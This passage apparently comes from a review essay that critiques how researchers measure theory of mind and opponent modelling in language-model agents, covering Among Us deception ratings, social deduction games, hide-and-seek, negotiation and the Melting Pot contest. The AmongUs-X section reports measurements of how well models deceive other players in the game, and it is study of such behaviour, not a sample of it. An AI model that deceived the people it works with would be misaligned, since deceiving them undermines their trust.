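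Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had already ranked as the worst-calibrated of 15 models on another benchmark. Joshi replies that general overconfidence would spread the errors evenly, whereas 99.3% of the excess Brier score in the first batch of games came from the high-confidence captures. But the Brier score squares each error, so confident mistakes would dominate the total for almost any overconfident model. Results from other models are better evidence that the problem isn't confined to Flash-Lite. GPT-5-mini was right in 2 of 14 such captures, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8, though these samples are too small to rank the models.

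Mirakhor, by contrast, reports that beliefs in AmongUs-X were well calibrated. His calibration charts pool the answers of many models, which can hide errors in opposite directions. If, at 70% stated confidence, one model is right 90% of the time and another 50%, an equal mix of their answers looks perfectly calibrated. The games also give players different evidence. In Among Us, players see who is in the room with them and sometimes witness a killing. For now, researchers who want to rely on stated confidence have to check it for the particular model and game.

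### What wins and votes leave out

In Among Us, crewmates do tasks around a spaceship while one or two impostors try to kill them. The crew wins by finishing the tasks or voting out every impostor. The impostors win by killing crewmates until the two sides are equal in number, or by surviving until time runs out. An impostor that stays out of sight can therefore win without deceiving anyone.

Mirakhor ran more than 8,700 games with 21 language models and rated each model on its wins in each role. Models with higher crewmate ratings were better at detecting impostors, with a correlation of 0.81. Impostor ratings had a correlation of only 0.22 with a measure of successful deception, and a somewhat higher one, 0.47, with survival. He concludes that ratings based on wins reflect detection but do not reflect deception at all.

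The finding about detection is fairly solid. "Entirely" is too strong for the finding about deception, because with 20 models, a correlation of 0.22 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.25 to 0.60. The models also showed little deception that the ratings could reflect. In games between copies of the same model, every model's deception score was negative, and the differences between groups of models were small. If some future models deceive well, their wins might reflect it. The benchmark also gives each killer an alibi and three cover stories to choose from, so even the direct measure of deception partly reflects the designer's work.

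Votes reflect agents' beliefs more directly than wins do, and researchers can record them without asking the agents any questions. In *SOCIALGYM*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) ran ten language models through 22 social games, six of them with hidden roles. They counted how often players on the majority side voted for a hidden opponent. In Resistance, where votes don't name a player, they instead counted how often a leader proposed a team without a spy. The table gives results for four of the ten models, in percent. An asterisk marks results that aren't reliably above chance.

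| Model | Werewolves | Undercover | Spyfall | Chameleon | Insider | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76 | 88 | 64 | 57 | 48 | 54 |
| GPT-5-mini | 77 | 99 | 60 | 82 | 27* | 57 |
| Gemma3-27B | 65 | 75 | 51 | 37 | 19* | 20* |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16* | 38* | 31* | 20* | 75 | 19* |
| Chance | 39–43 | 33–44 | 36–39 | 25 | 25 | 18–26 |

GPT-4o was the only model of the ten that reliably beat chance in all six games. The other nine could still have a real but modest advantage in every game. If each game had an 80% chance of detecting such an advantage, a model would pass all six tests only 26% of the time. He et al. also warn that failing to beat chance reliably doesn't show that a model plays at chance. Still, the smallest models did badly in most of the games. None of the ten is a frontier model as of late 2026.

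The Insider column shows how votes can mislead. In this game, players ask yes-or-no questions to find a secret word that one of them, the Insider, already knows. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, caught the Insider far more often than GPT-5-mini did because its questions were so poor that the Insider usually had to say the word itself, which gave it away. One player then accused the Insider, and the others copied the accusation word for word. GPT-5-mini's players found the word together, so a correct guess didn't reveal who had already known it.

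In Werewolves, much of the villagers' success comes from information shared by one villager, the Seer, who can secretly inspect other players' roles. When He and colleagues removed the discussion, the Seer still voted for a werewolf 60% of the time, but the other villagers' rate fell from 53% to 40%, about the same as chance. GPT-5-mini's villagers won 96% of their games with discussion and 30% without. Replacing each speech with a private reasoning turn didn't help, so the lost information mattered more than the lost time to think. A correct vote in the normal game may therefore show only that a villager believed the Seer. Deciding whom to believe is also a form of opponent modelling, but a smaller task than working out a werewolf's identity from its behaviour.

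### Whether a stated belief drives the action

The main objection to belief elicitation is that an agent may make up its answer and decide how to act in some other way. If so, an accurate answer is weak evidence of how the agent chose its vote, and a wrong one doesn't explain a bad vote.

Karpov and colleagues compared each vote in the DeepSeek games with the player that a copy of the voting agent had just ranked as most suspicious. They matched in 176 of 204 cases (86.3%), compared with 23.5% expected from random votes. This is good evidence that the answers and votes are related, but the answers can't have caused the votes, because the voting agent never saw them. Both come from the same conversation, and an agent that simply repeated the latest accusation would also name the same player twice. A stricter test would measure how often the vote went to whoever the other players had accused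 most. Asking an agent who is most suspicious is also very close to asking how it will vote.

The wording of the question also matters. In one game, an agent called Bailey moved another player, Gray, to the top of its suspicion ranking while still labelling Gray a Villager with 75% confidence, and then voted for Gray. This may be consistent if Bailey was even surer that everyone else was innocent. Gray's vote is harder to explain, because Gray voted for Bailey after just labelling Bailey a Villager and Logan as Mafia.

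Asking an agent the same question several times tests whether it has a settled answer. Karpov and colleagues put the suspicion question five times to copies of an agent at each of nine points and compared the answers in pairs. The answers disagreed in 42 of 90 pairs. All the disagreements came from introductions and night phases, while all five answers agreed at the two voting points and the one discussion point. Nine points is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense. Agents seem to invent a suspect when they have little evidence and to give stable answers once discussion has given them some.

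In Regent Chess, belief and action were almost unrelated. Joshi looked at 91 captures on turns when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had named at least two possible Regents. The model captured a piece it had named in 26.4% of cases, slightly below the 29.2% expected if captures and beliefs were unrelated. In one game, the model gave two pieces probabilities of 70% and 20%, captured a third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because the third piece was the Regent. Scoring by wins would count this as a correct inference, although the model hadn't made one.

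This doesn't mean that the model ignored its beliefs in general. A chess player can take a piece for many reasons, whereas a villager votes mainly to remove a suspect. The objection is therefore stronger for some actions than for others, and researchers should compare beliefs with decisions that ought to depend on them. Taking a worthless pawn that the model has called the Regent would be more informative than taking an undefended queen.

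### Notes that agents write for themselves

When an agent can read its own earlier notes, the beliefs it wrote down can influence its play. *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026) studied this in 20 poker sessions, each with three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 playing up to 100 hands. In half the sessions, the agents could keep a file of notes between hands. The agents also received advice on poker strategy in half the sessions with notes and half of those without. The researchers graded the notes from 0 (nothing about opponents) to 5 (considers what an opponent thinks of the agent).

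Agents with files wrote notes about their opponents' habits and how to exploit them, with or without the poker advice. Every session without files got a 0. Lin and Hou conclude that persistent memory is necessary and sufficient for this kind of opponent modelling, and Joshi cites the result in similar terms. But the researchers graded the files, which they had forbidden the other agents to write, so an agent that tracked its opponents perfectly without taking notes would also have got a 0. Questioning copies of the agents in both groups, as Karpov and colleagues do in Mafia, would have been fairer.

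In Lin and Hou's study, agents with memory followed a standard chart of opening decisions 67% of the time, compared with 79% for agents without it, and they seemed to change their play more after first labelling an opponent. This may be because they were exploiting their opponents, but their labels weren't very accurate. Only 31 of 56 matched the direction in which the opponent's play differed from the average, which is not significantly better than chance, though stronger labels tended to go to players who differed more. All the players were copies of one model, so there may have been little to learn about them.

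The experiment is reasonable evidence that notes change how an agent plays. It doesn't show that the notes were good models of the opponents, or that agents without notes had no such models. The researchers say that opponent modelling emerged without prompting, but they had told the agents that received no strategy advice to track their opponents.

### Reading beliefs from a model's activations

Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's internal activations without asking it anything. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of language models reading short stories. The probes could classify a belief as true or false from a character's point of view, even when this differed from what the reader knew. Information can be present in a model's activations without the model using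 it, so the researchers also shifted the activations along directions taken from the probes. This changed how well the models answered questions about the characters' beliefs.

That is stronger evidence than a correlation between two outputs, because the researchers changed one thing and observed a change in another. But the models were answering questions about stories, so the experiment tested literal theory of mind. In Mafia, the equivalent would be to shift an agent's internal representation of whether Logan is Mafia and see whether its vote changes. Researchers without access to a model's activations can still insert a belief into the agent's prompt and observe what it does, but this tests how the agent uses a belief it didn't have to infer.

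## Inferring an opponent from its moves, or using information supplied

An agent can act on a correct prediction that it didn't work out for itself, but the third premise of the argument requires it to have inferred the prediction from interaction. To test this, researchers can measure how well an agent plays using its own beliefs about the opponent, then supply the correct beliefs and see how much its play improves. If they also test it with random beliefs, they can see how much the agent's own inference helped.

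### Opponents with known beliefs

Xie and colleagues compared all three conditions on recorded ten-round matches of their two-place hide-and-seek game, and also had models play live 50-round matches. The six opponents were k-ToM agents at levels 0, 1 and 2, a Q-learner (which comes to favour whichever choice has scored best), a win-stay/lose-shift player, and a player with a fixed bias towards one place. Because the opponents were programs, the researchers could look up the exact probability that an opponent would go left in the next round. For the k-ToM agents, they could also look up the opponent's belief, the probability it assigned to the focal agent going left.

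They could therefore score a forecast against the true probability, not just against the move that followed. If the opponent has a 70% chance of going left and the forecast is 60%, the squared error is 0.01. A constant forecast of 50%, the baseline for most of the results, would give an error of 0.04.

The study has three kinds of test. In live play, the model's choices affect what the opponent does next, and the model's score is its payoff. In fixed-history tests, the model reads the record of a match, usually ten rounds long, and forecasts the next move, so its forecast can't affect later moves. In the third kind, the prompt includes information that a player would normally have to infer.

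### Better play without better forecasts

Untrained language models lost to the level-2 opponent. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, averaged −13.5 points per match as a seeker and −14.4 as a hider. A version ten times as large did about as badly. Choosing by coin toss would have averaged zero, so these models lost because the opponent could predict them.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B on records of matches against all six opponents, using the best reply to the opponent's actual move as the correct answer. Its payoff against the level-2 opponent rose to +2.3 as a seeker and −1.2 as a hider. This is a big improvement, but choosing by coin flip would earn about the same, so the model may simply have become harder to predict.

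The gains carried over unevenly to live play against GPT-5.4. The trained model averaged +1.9 as a seeker but −14.7 as a hider, meaning GPT-5.4 found it in about 32 of the 50 rounds. A different version, trained by reinforcement learning, raised its payoff as a hider from 25.1 to 33.4 against the win-stay/lose-shift player between its 100th and 600th training updates, but its payoff against GPT-5.4 fell from −7.3 to −17.5.

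Training on good replies also didn't teach the model to forecast well. On six fixed histories, a version that had learnt to state a prediction before its move had a forecast error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for a constant guess. Its reports of the opponent's beliefs were also worse than a constant guess, with an error of 0.016 against 0.011. Six histories is a small sample, and the researchers took the forecasts from the probabilities the model gave to its two possible answers, which penalizes overconfidence. But overconfidence can't fully explain the poor forecasts, because within matches they tended to fall when the true probability rose.

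### What a description of the opponent is worth

In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B directly on the true probabilities of the k-ToM opponents' moves. Each prompt contained the record of play and the opponent's level, its parameters, and the starting values of the quantities it tracks, but not its current beliefs or the rules for updating them. Training cut the forecast error from 0.081 to 0.010, compared with 0.059 for the constant guess.

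The researchers then removed the specification of the opponent. On 60 new matches, the squared error was 0.01206 with the specification and 0.05182 without it, so the typical miss grew from about 11 percentage points to about 23. Most of what the model had learnt seems to have depended on having the opponent specified.

This comparison is slightly unfair because the model had never seen a prompt without a specification. The researchers therefore trained it further, leaving out the specification in half of the examples. Its error without the specification fell to 0.034, compared with 0.049 for a version that had the same amount of extra training with the specification always present. Unfamiliar prompts had therefore caused some of the increase in error. But the model trained on both kinds of prompt had an error of only 0.009 when it was given the specification, so having to identify the opponent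 still made its error nearly four times as high. The extra training also improved forecasts only for opponents at levels 1 and 2, and made forecasts of the level-0 opponent worse.

Even an ideal observer couldn't close this gap completely, because a few moves could often have come from several different opponents. The researchers didn't calculate how well such an observer would do, so the results don't show how much of the remaining error was avoidable.

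### Supplying GPT-5.4 with correct beliefs

GPT-5.4, which had no training on the game, calculated its opponent's next-move probability to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 decisions when the researchers gave it the exact rules by which the opponent updates. When it had neither the rules nor the opponent's identity, its forecast error over 24 other matches was 0.059. A predictor trained by the researchers on similar matches had an error of 0.019 from the same observations. The observations therefore contained enough information for much better forecasts, at least for a predictor that had learnt what sort of opponents to expect.

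In the same 24 matches, GPT-5.4's reports of what its opponent believed had an error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for a constant guess. Such reports can still contain useful information. Suppose the model reports 20% when the opponent's belief is 45%, and 80% when it is 55%. Every report is on the correct side of 50%, but the error is 0.0625, compared with 0.0025 for a constant guess of 50%.

Xie and colleagues tested whether more accurate estimates of an opponent's belief would improve GPT-5.4's choices. They took 54 decisions from six matches and replaced the model's estimates with the true values. GPT-5.4 had chosen the best action in 36 decisions (66.7%) with its own estimates, and it did so in 52 (96.3%) with the true values.

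However, the supplied belief made the decision easy, because in both roles the agent only has to go where the opponent doesn't expect it. If a hider expects the seeker to go left, the hider will probably go right, so the seeker should go right too. If a seeker expects the hider to go left, the seeker will probably search there, so the hider should go right. GPT-5.4 could follow this rule without understanding how its opponent had formed the belief.

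### The shuffled-belief control

The researchers tested whether GPT-5.4 improved just because an authoritative-looking number in the prompt led it to think about the opponent. They supplied shuffled beliefs, which were real values taken from other matches and should have helped as much as true beliefs if any number would do. Instead, true beliefs lowered expected regret by 0.296 points per decision compared with shuffled beliefs, and by 0.187 compared with GPT-5.4's own beliefs. Both differences are well outside the margin of error.

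By subtraction, GPT-5.4 did about 0.11 points better with its own beliefs than with shuffled ones, so its own inference closed about 37% of the gap between shuffled and correct beliefs. This figure is rough because a shuffled belief can contradict the history the model is given, which can mislead it more than having no belief would. Supplying "50%" every time would have been a more neutral comparison.

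Shuffled beliefs are a useful control because a model can react to a supplied belief whether or not the belief is correct. When the researchers gave true and shuffled beliefs to a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning, its choice differed between the two in 62 of 600 decisions. But the true beliefs did not clearly improve its forecasts. If the researchers had only checked whether the model's behaviour changed, they would have concluded that it was using the beliefs.

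Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 is better at using good information about an opponent than at inferring it. Their evidence comes from a preprint about one game with two actions. They tested supplied beliefs on only six matches, and never in live play. The Qwen and GPT-5.4 experiments also differ in their prompts, histories and training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

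### When using information is the harder part

Other models have had trouble with the step that GPT-5.4 did easily. Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B was asked to predict the opponent's next move and then name its own best action. The action fitted the prediction in 959 of 1,000 decisions when it played as a hider, but in only 394 when it played as a seeker. In both roles it mostly avoided the predicted place, although a seeker should go there. Similarly, Llama-3 played badly at rock-paper-scissors even when Riemer and colleagues told it the partner's next move.

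*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied both steps in three open models, using repeated two-action games, a larger version of a simple poker game, and a hidden-role word game. The researchers trained probes to read hidden facts about the game, such as an opponent's strategy or cards, from the models' internal activations. In four of five tasks, the probes were more accurate than the models' answers. GPT-5.4's poor belief reports may therefore understate what it had inferred, but this explanation would also have to account for GPT-5.4 choosing the wrong action a third of the time.

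A probe can also do some of the inference itself. Sobotka and colleagues checked for this by training equally simple predictors on the raw facts in the prompt. These predictors did much worse than the probes at finding an equilibrium or an opponent's type, but almost as well at estimating an opponent's fixed strategy, which mainly requires counting its moves.

According to the researchers, playing the best response to the decoded beliefs would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. But putting those beliefs in the prompt didn't consistently help the models. In the repeated games, the models were prompted to answer with a single letter, whereas GPT-5.4 could reason before it chose. The decoded beliefs were also imperfect, while Xie's were exact. Either difference might explain why supplying beliefs helped in one study but not consistently in the other.

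### Training a model to infer

A model can learn to infer information about its opponents without being told the right answers. In *EpiAgent* (2026), a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 played bargaining and a simple form of poker against copies of itself. Each player had a secret persona, such as a particular negotiating or betting style. Before each move, the model guessed its opponent's persona. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened next, assuming the guess was correct. Suppose the model expects an aggressive player to bet 60% of the time and a cautious one 20% of the time. If the opponent bets, the guess "aggressive" earns −0.51 and the guess "cautious" earns −1.61. Training alternated between improving these guesses and improving the moves based on them.

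The researchers then tested the trained model with a random persona, its own guess at the persona, and the true persona. The table gives its average reward against a standard language-model agent. The last column is calculated from the others and gives the share of the reward gap between the random and true personas that the model's own guesses closed.

| Game and role | Random | Own guess | True | Gap closed |
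|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first role | 0.009 | 0.160 | 0.197 | 80% |
| Bargaining, second role | 0.406 | 0.429 | 0.506 | 23% |
| Poker, first role | 0.049 | 0.181 | 0.232 | 72% |
| Poker, second role | 0.091 | 0.172 | 0.195 | 78% |

This is good evidence that the model inferred something from its opponent's behaviour and used it. Only the guesses differed between conditions, so better general skill at bargaining or poker can't explain the result. But the model was choosing among three personas in bargaining and four in poker, all of which it had met in training. This resembles Bayesian inference over a short list of types more than working out an unfamiliar strategy.

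### Beliefs computed outside the model

Another program can also infer the opponent's hidden information for the agent. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, nine copies of a DeepSeek model played Werewolf, three as werewolves and six on the good side. In one condition, each agent's prompt included estimates of the other players' roles. The good side won 39.0% of 200 games with the estimates and 20.5% of 200 without them. Each game with the estimates was paired with a game without them that used the same random seed. The good side won only with the estimates in 58 pairs and only without them in 21, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

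The language model didn't compute these estimates. A separate program did, using only what the player in question could see and rules that the researchers had written by hand. When something happened, such as an accusation, the program changed the log-odds that a player had a given role by

Δ = *w* × *d* × *c*,

where *w* is the weight of that kind of evidence, *d* is whether it points towards or away from the role, and *c* is how credible the observer finds the source. Suppose an agent thinks there is a one-in-three chance that another player is a werewolf. With made-up values of *w* = 1.5 and *d* = 1, an accusation from a trusted player (*c* = 0.8) would raise this to 62%, and the same accusation from a distrusted one (*c* = 0.2) would raise it only to 40%.

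The higher win rate therefore reflects the whole system, including rules that its designers wrote for Werewolf. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) divided the work in the same way for Avalon, another hidden-role game. A probabilistic model inferred which side each player was on, and a language model handled the conversation. Their agent won 67% of its games against people. That win rate measures the two models together, and a developer who reused only the language model would lose the part that did the inferring.

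It isn't clear that the Werewolf agents used the contents of the estimates. They acted against the top suspect only about 21% of the time. The good side won 25.3% of games when only it received estimates, and 31.3% when only the werewolves received them. The researchers take this as evidence against the simple explanation that the estimates helped whoever had them. But with 150 games in each condition, a difference of six percentage points could easily be due to chance.

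The most specific change was in how the witch, a good-side player with one dose of poison, used it. Witches without estimates used the poison in 29 of 200 games and poisoned a good-side player 22 times. Witches with estimates used it 11 times and poisoned a good-side player four times. Both groups poisoned seven werewolves, so the estimates may have made witches more cautious without making them better at identifying werewolves.

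The researchers don't attribute the higher win rate to the contents of the beliefs. They say that shuffling the estimates while leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged would show whether the contents matter. GPT-5.4 passed a test of this kind in hide-and-seek, but nobody has run one in this version of Werewolf. The agents without estimates were also given a prompt written for agents that had them, which may have made their play worse.

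### Recovering preferences from offers

The best results for untrained language models come from negotiation. Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling*, showed eight models the offers that one side had made in a negotiation and asked what that side wanted. In their set-up, the value of a deal *o* to a negotiator is

*U*(*o*) = Σ_i *W*_i *V*_i(*o*),

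where *W*_i is the importance of issue *i*, such as the destination of a holiday, and *V*_i is how much the negotiator likes the option that the deal includes for that issue. The models had to estimate all of these numbers from at most 20 rounds of offers.

The researchers then ranked every possible deal by its estimated value and correlated this ranking with the true one. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The researchers also tested two classical methods, which measure how often the negotiator asks for each option and how rarely it changes its position on each issue.

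| Negotiation | Language models, lowest to highest | Two classical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.71–0.80 | 0.52, 0.71 |
| Holiday | 0.70–0.80 | 0.63, 0.76 |
| Fruit | 0.70–0.83 | 0.77, 0.83 |
| Energy | 0.56–0.76 | 0.74, 0.76 |
| Island | 0.58–0.85 | 0.89, 0.90 |

The best language model clearly beat both classical methods in two of the five negotiations, and even in Holiday only two of the eight models did so. Kuru and colleagues therefore overstate the results when they conclude that language models generally beat the classical methods in most of these negotiations. Still, the models had no training on the task, and they inferred a good deal of information they had not been given.

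The task may also be easier than it looks. If a negotiation has four equally important issues with four evenly spaced options each, and a negotiator opens by asking for its ideal deal, someone who read only that offer could rank all 256 possible deals by how many of their terms match it. That ranking would correlate at 0.76 with the negotiator's true ranking, about the same as the language models' scores in Holiday, which also has four issues with four options each. The correlation would be lower if some issues mattered more than others. At least one of the study's four scripted negotiators does open with its ideal deal, so this baseline would have been worth including.

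The models in this study never negotiated, so it doesn't show whether they could use their estimates in a negotiation. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six GPT-4.1 agents bargaining over a sports facility. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone. The table compares agents that had no explicit estimates of each other's preferences with agents that got estimates from three methods. The error shown is for one leading agent's estimates of the others.

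| Source of the estimates | Squared error | Negotiations in which all six agreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 directly | 163 | 32% |
| Bayesian model, offers only | 189 | 56% |
| Bayesian model, offers and messages | 159 | 62% |

GPT-4.1's direct estimates were more accurate than those of the Bayesian model that saw only offers, but they led to far fewer agreements and were even slightly worse than having no explicit estimates. Konishi and colleagues suggest that their combined method did best partly because its errors were more even across the parties. Evenness can't explain why the offers-only model led to more agreements than GPT-4.1, because the offers-only model's errors were the most uneven of the three. Another possible reason is that a Bayesian estimate changes gradually as evidence comes in, while a language model that starts afresh each round may produce contradictory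 estimates, which an average error wouldn't show. The agents using GPT-4.1's direct estimates inferred preferences fairly well but gained nothing from doing so, which is the reverse of GPT-5.4's pattern in hide-and-seek.

### Why inference succeeds in some tasks

Kuru and colleagues' prompt told the negotiation models that negotiators' early offers reflect their true ideals, and that issues they change often matter less to them than issues they rarely change. The classical methods rely on much the same assumptions. The models therefore had to infer an opponent's preferences, but not how those preferences show in its behaviour. GPT-5.4 also did very well at hide-and-seek once it had the rules connecting its opponent's beliefs to the opponent's moves. Rerunning the negotiation study without this guidance in the prompt would show how much it contributed.

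A negotiator's preferences also stay the same, so each offer adds evidence about one fixed target. A k-ToM opponent revises its beliefs after every round, and the level-2 version tracks 37 numbers. Its moves are also less informative than offers, because a move in hide-and-seek is a choice between two places, while an offer picks out one of at least 240 possible deals. Ten hide-and-seek moves have about a thousand possible sequences, fewer than two offers have.

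The scoring also differs. A ranking can be perfect even if every estimated value is too high, whereas squared error penalizes overconfidence even when a forecast is directionally correct. This difference may explain some of the contrast between good inference in negotiation and poor inference in hide-and-seek.

Some histories of play fit more than one kind of opponent. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, the language model played 250 games of the prisoner's dilemma and saw only the last ten rounds. It readily recognised opponents that always cooperated or always defected, but at the end of almost half of its rounds against Tit-for-Tat, it had the wrong belief about its opponent. Once both players have defected for ten rounds, Tit-for-Tat looks exactly like an opponent that always defects, and the model can't tell them apart by reasoning about that record.

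The agent could find out by cooperating once. With the payoffs used earlier, this would lower its score for that round by two points, and a Tit-for-Tat opponent would reveal its strategy by cooperating in the next. In live play, inferring an opponent's strategy can therefore depend on choosing moves that reveal it. Fixed-history tests, including those with GPT-5.4 and the negotiation models, omit this part of the task because someone else has already chosen the moves.

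## How the design of a scenario changes the score

Premise 3 also fails if the scenario produced the agent's success. For example, the other players may have earned most of the points, or the developers may have known the game so well that they left the agent nothing to infer. Other design choices lower scores and can make an agent that understands its opponent seem not to.

### When the background agents do the work

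The 2021 version of Melting Pot includes a cooking game in which a counter divides the kitchen, so no player can make a dish alone. Leibo and colleagues tested six kinds of trained agent in this game, and an agent that acted at random. In one scenario, the random agent scored 198.6. The best trained agent, which used A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, scored 211.7 after a billion steps of training.

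The background players must have earned nearly all of these points. When only the tested agents were in the kitchen, every kind scored 0.0, including the random one. None of them had learnt to cook, but they got credit for meals the background players made.

Leibo and colleagues present their main results on a scale from 0 for the worst agent in a scenario to 1 for the best, which hides the problem. The worst agent here was V-MPO, a newer algorithm, with 125.0. The best was an "exploiter", an A3C agent trained in that very scenario, with 268.9. On this scale, the random agent gets 0.51 and the ordinary A3C agent gets 0.60. If the scale starts from the random agent instead, A3C gets only

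(211.7 − 198.6) / (268.9 − 198.6) = 0.19,

and V-MPO gets −1.05. V-MPO had the best average across the whole suite, but in this kitchen it seems to have got in its partners' way more than an agent moving at random.

The second scale is unreliable when the exploiter, which sets its upper end, scores poorly. In one scenario of another game, Commons Harvest: Closed, the exploiter and the random agent both scored zero, so the formula would divide by zero, even though V-MPO scored 81.2.

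Beating a random agent also shows only that random play doesn't explain the score. In a prisoner's dilemma scenario with seven players who always cooperate, the random agent scored 1.9 and A3C scored 30.9. The cooperators' behavior alone clearly didn't produce A3C's score, but an agent that always defects could have exploited them without any model of them. A designer therefore needs to test simple fixed strategies as well as random play. In cooperative games, a partner that does nothing is another useful control. Cross and colleagues included such a partner in their cooking tests, and any points that pair scored must have come from the focal agent's actions.

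### Programs written for known games

Developers who know which games a test will use can work out good play themselves and write it into the agent. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition in which this approach won. More than 100 teams entered, and all of them knew the four games, called substrates, in advance. They could practise on 22 public scenarios, while the final ranking used 51 others whose background players they couldn't inspect. Of the 23 teams in the final, eight beat the best published baseline. The winning entry consisted of a separate set of hand-written rules for each substrate.

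In Territory: Rooms, the winner used the scenario's rules to tell copies of its own player from strangers. Nine players claim walls for points, and they can also destroy walls and eliminate each other. The winner's players began with a fixed routine of turning and firing a paint beam. They treated a neighbour that did the same as a copy and any other neighbour as a stranger. Later, each copy fired the beam once to identify itself whenever it met a player for the first time. It had only eight other players to greet, so any player that fired the beam more than eight times had to be a stranger. The copies then attacked any strangers they could reach, using the delay before a stranger that had just fired could fire again.

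The program sorts players into two types and predicts when each can next shoot, which is a kind of opponent modelling. But the programmers had worked out the types and how to recognise them before the match. The score is therefore good evidence that they understood the game, but only weak evidence that their program could infer anything about an opponent they hadn't planned for.

Other rules involved even less modelling. In Clean Up, apples stop growing if nobody cleans the river. The two copies nearest the water at step 35 became cleaners. Each switched to picking apples if it had seen no dirt for 20 steps or had recently seen enough other players in the water. In the prisoner's dilemma, a copy gathered two items of one colour, preferably red, and then approached the nearest player.

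The contest's scoring encouraged agents to treat copies of themselves differently from strangers. Only the focal players' points counted, so a team lost no points by harming the background players. In one recorded episode, two focal agents killed the only background player and shared its territory. Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the background players badly off, especially when the entries were hand-written. They admit that they expected learning agents not to exploit the difference between the two groups and hadn't considered hand-written programs.

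The held-out scenarios were meant to prevent such tailoring, but 12 of the 51 had already appeared in a ten-day practice phase, in which teams saw their scores and could change their entries. The organisers also suspect that the final scenarios resembled the public ones more than intended.

Averaging scores across substrates also helped specialists. The top two entries did very well in a few substrates and badly in others. The contest gave the best baseline a score of 1 and set no upper limit, so an entry that scores 3 in one substrate and 0.5 in three others averages 1.125 and beats an entry that scores 1.1 in all four. Trivedi and colleagues now think they should have ranked the teams within each substrate.

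They also suggest that hand-written rules won because people could easily understand these games, and that trained agents might win in more complicated ones. That may be true, but a more complicated game is also harder to learn, so an agent could fail for reasons unrelated to other players.

### Scenarios that don't need the ability

A scenario can include unfamiliar players without giving the agent much reason to pay attention to them. In Melting Pot's Pure Coordination, eight players collect coloured items, and two players who meet get points if their colours match, whichever colour they choose. The table gives the average scores of Leibo and colleagues' A3C agents and of exploiters trained in each scenario.

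| Players | A3C | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Eight familiar agents (as in training) | 4.4 | – |
| Seven familiar agents and one stranger | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| One agent and seven strangers who prefer colour A | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| One agent and seven strangers who prefer colour B | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| One agent and seven strangers who prefer colour C | 1.6 | 3.2 |

With one stranger, A3C kept about 90% of its training score. Leibo and colleagues explain that agents in this scenario mostly meet familiar players, so the habits they learnt in training are usually good enough. With seven strangers, A3C kept only between 25% and 61%. An agent that copied its neighbours should do about equally well with each colour, but A3C did more than twice as well with colour A as with colour B. It was probably following a habit that happened to suit some strangers better than others. A developer who ran only the scenario with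 one stranger could easily conclude that A3C adapts to unfamiliar players.

Researchers can also label what each scenario demands and use the labels to estimate what an agent can do. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, did this for the contest entries with a method called a measurement layout. A demand is something that success in a scenario is supposed to require, such as reciprocity or following a local convention. For scenario *i* and demand *j*, the model calculates

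λ_ij = (1 − δ_ij) ρ + δ_ij θ_j,

where δ_ij is 1 if the scenario has the demand and 0 if it doesn't. θ_j is the entry's ability to meet that demand, and ρ is its "base chance", which takes the place of the ability when the demand is absent. The predicted score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the product of the λ values for all the demands. Multiplying them means that strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in another. The researchers then used Bayesian inference to work backwards from each entry's actual scores to the values of θ and ρ that best explain them.

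Suppose one entry has a base chance of 0.95 but a reciprocity of 0.5, while another has 0.9 for both. The model has seven demands, so in a scenario with none of them, the first entry's predicted score is 0.95⁷, or 0.70, and the second's is 0.9⁷, or 0.48. In a scenario that demands only reciprocity, the first entry drops to 0.95⁶ × 0.5, or 0.37, while the second stays at 0.48. Across a mix of these two kinds of scenario, the first entry has the higher average if fewer than about two thirds demand reciprocity, so the designer can decide which entry wins by choosing the mix.

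Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the contest's leading entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward prosocial abilities. They found that higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions than some of those above them. Several learning agents had high base chances, as did the hand-written winner.

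The finding about base chances is weaker than it looks. Some of the demands were present in only a few scenarios, so for many scenarios the predicted score depends mostly on ρ, and an entry with a high average will tend to get a high ρ whatever it is good at. The result for reciprocity is more informative because it conflicts with the overall ranking. But the model does not account for which game a scenario belongs to, so an entry might appear poor at reciprocity because it was poor at the games that had this label. An earlier layout by Trivedi and colleagues included the games. In that analysis, the top-scoring entry was the worst at the prisoner's dilemma of the eight they examined.

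The labels contain some information about the scores. When Trivedi and colleagues used the layouts to predict scores held out of the fitting, the average squared error was 0.025, compared with 0.042 for always predicting each entry's own average. A standard machine-learning model, which gives no estimates of ability, had an error of 0.012, so the layouts leave out a good deal of what determines the scores.

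The seven demands don't include opponent modelling itself, so a designer applying the method here would have to label how much each scenario rewards adapting to the opponent. Riemer and colleagues' regret measure could help with this.

### Winning because other players make mistakes

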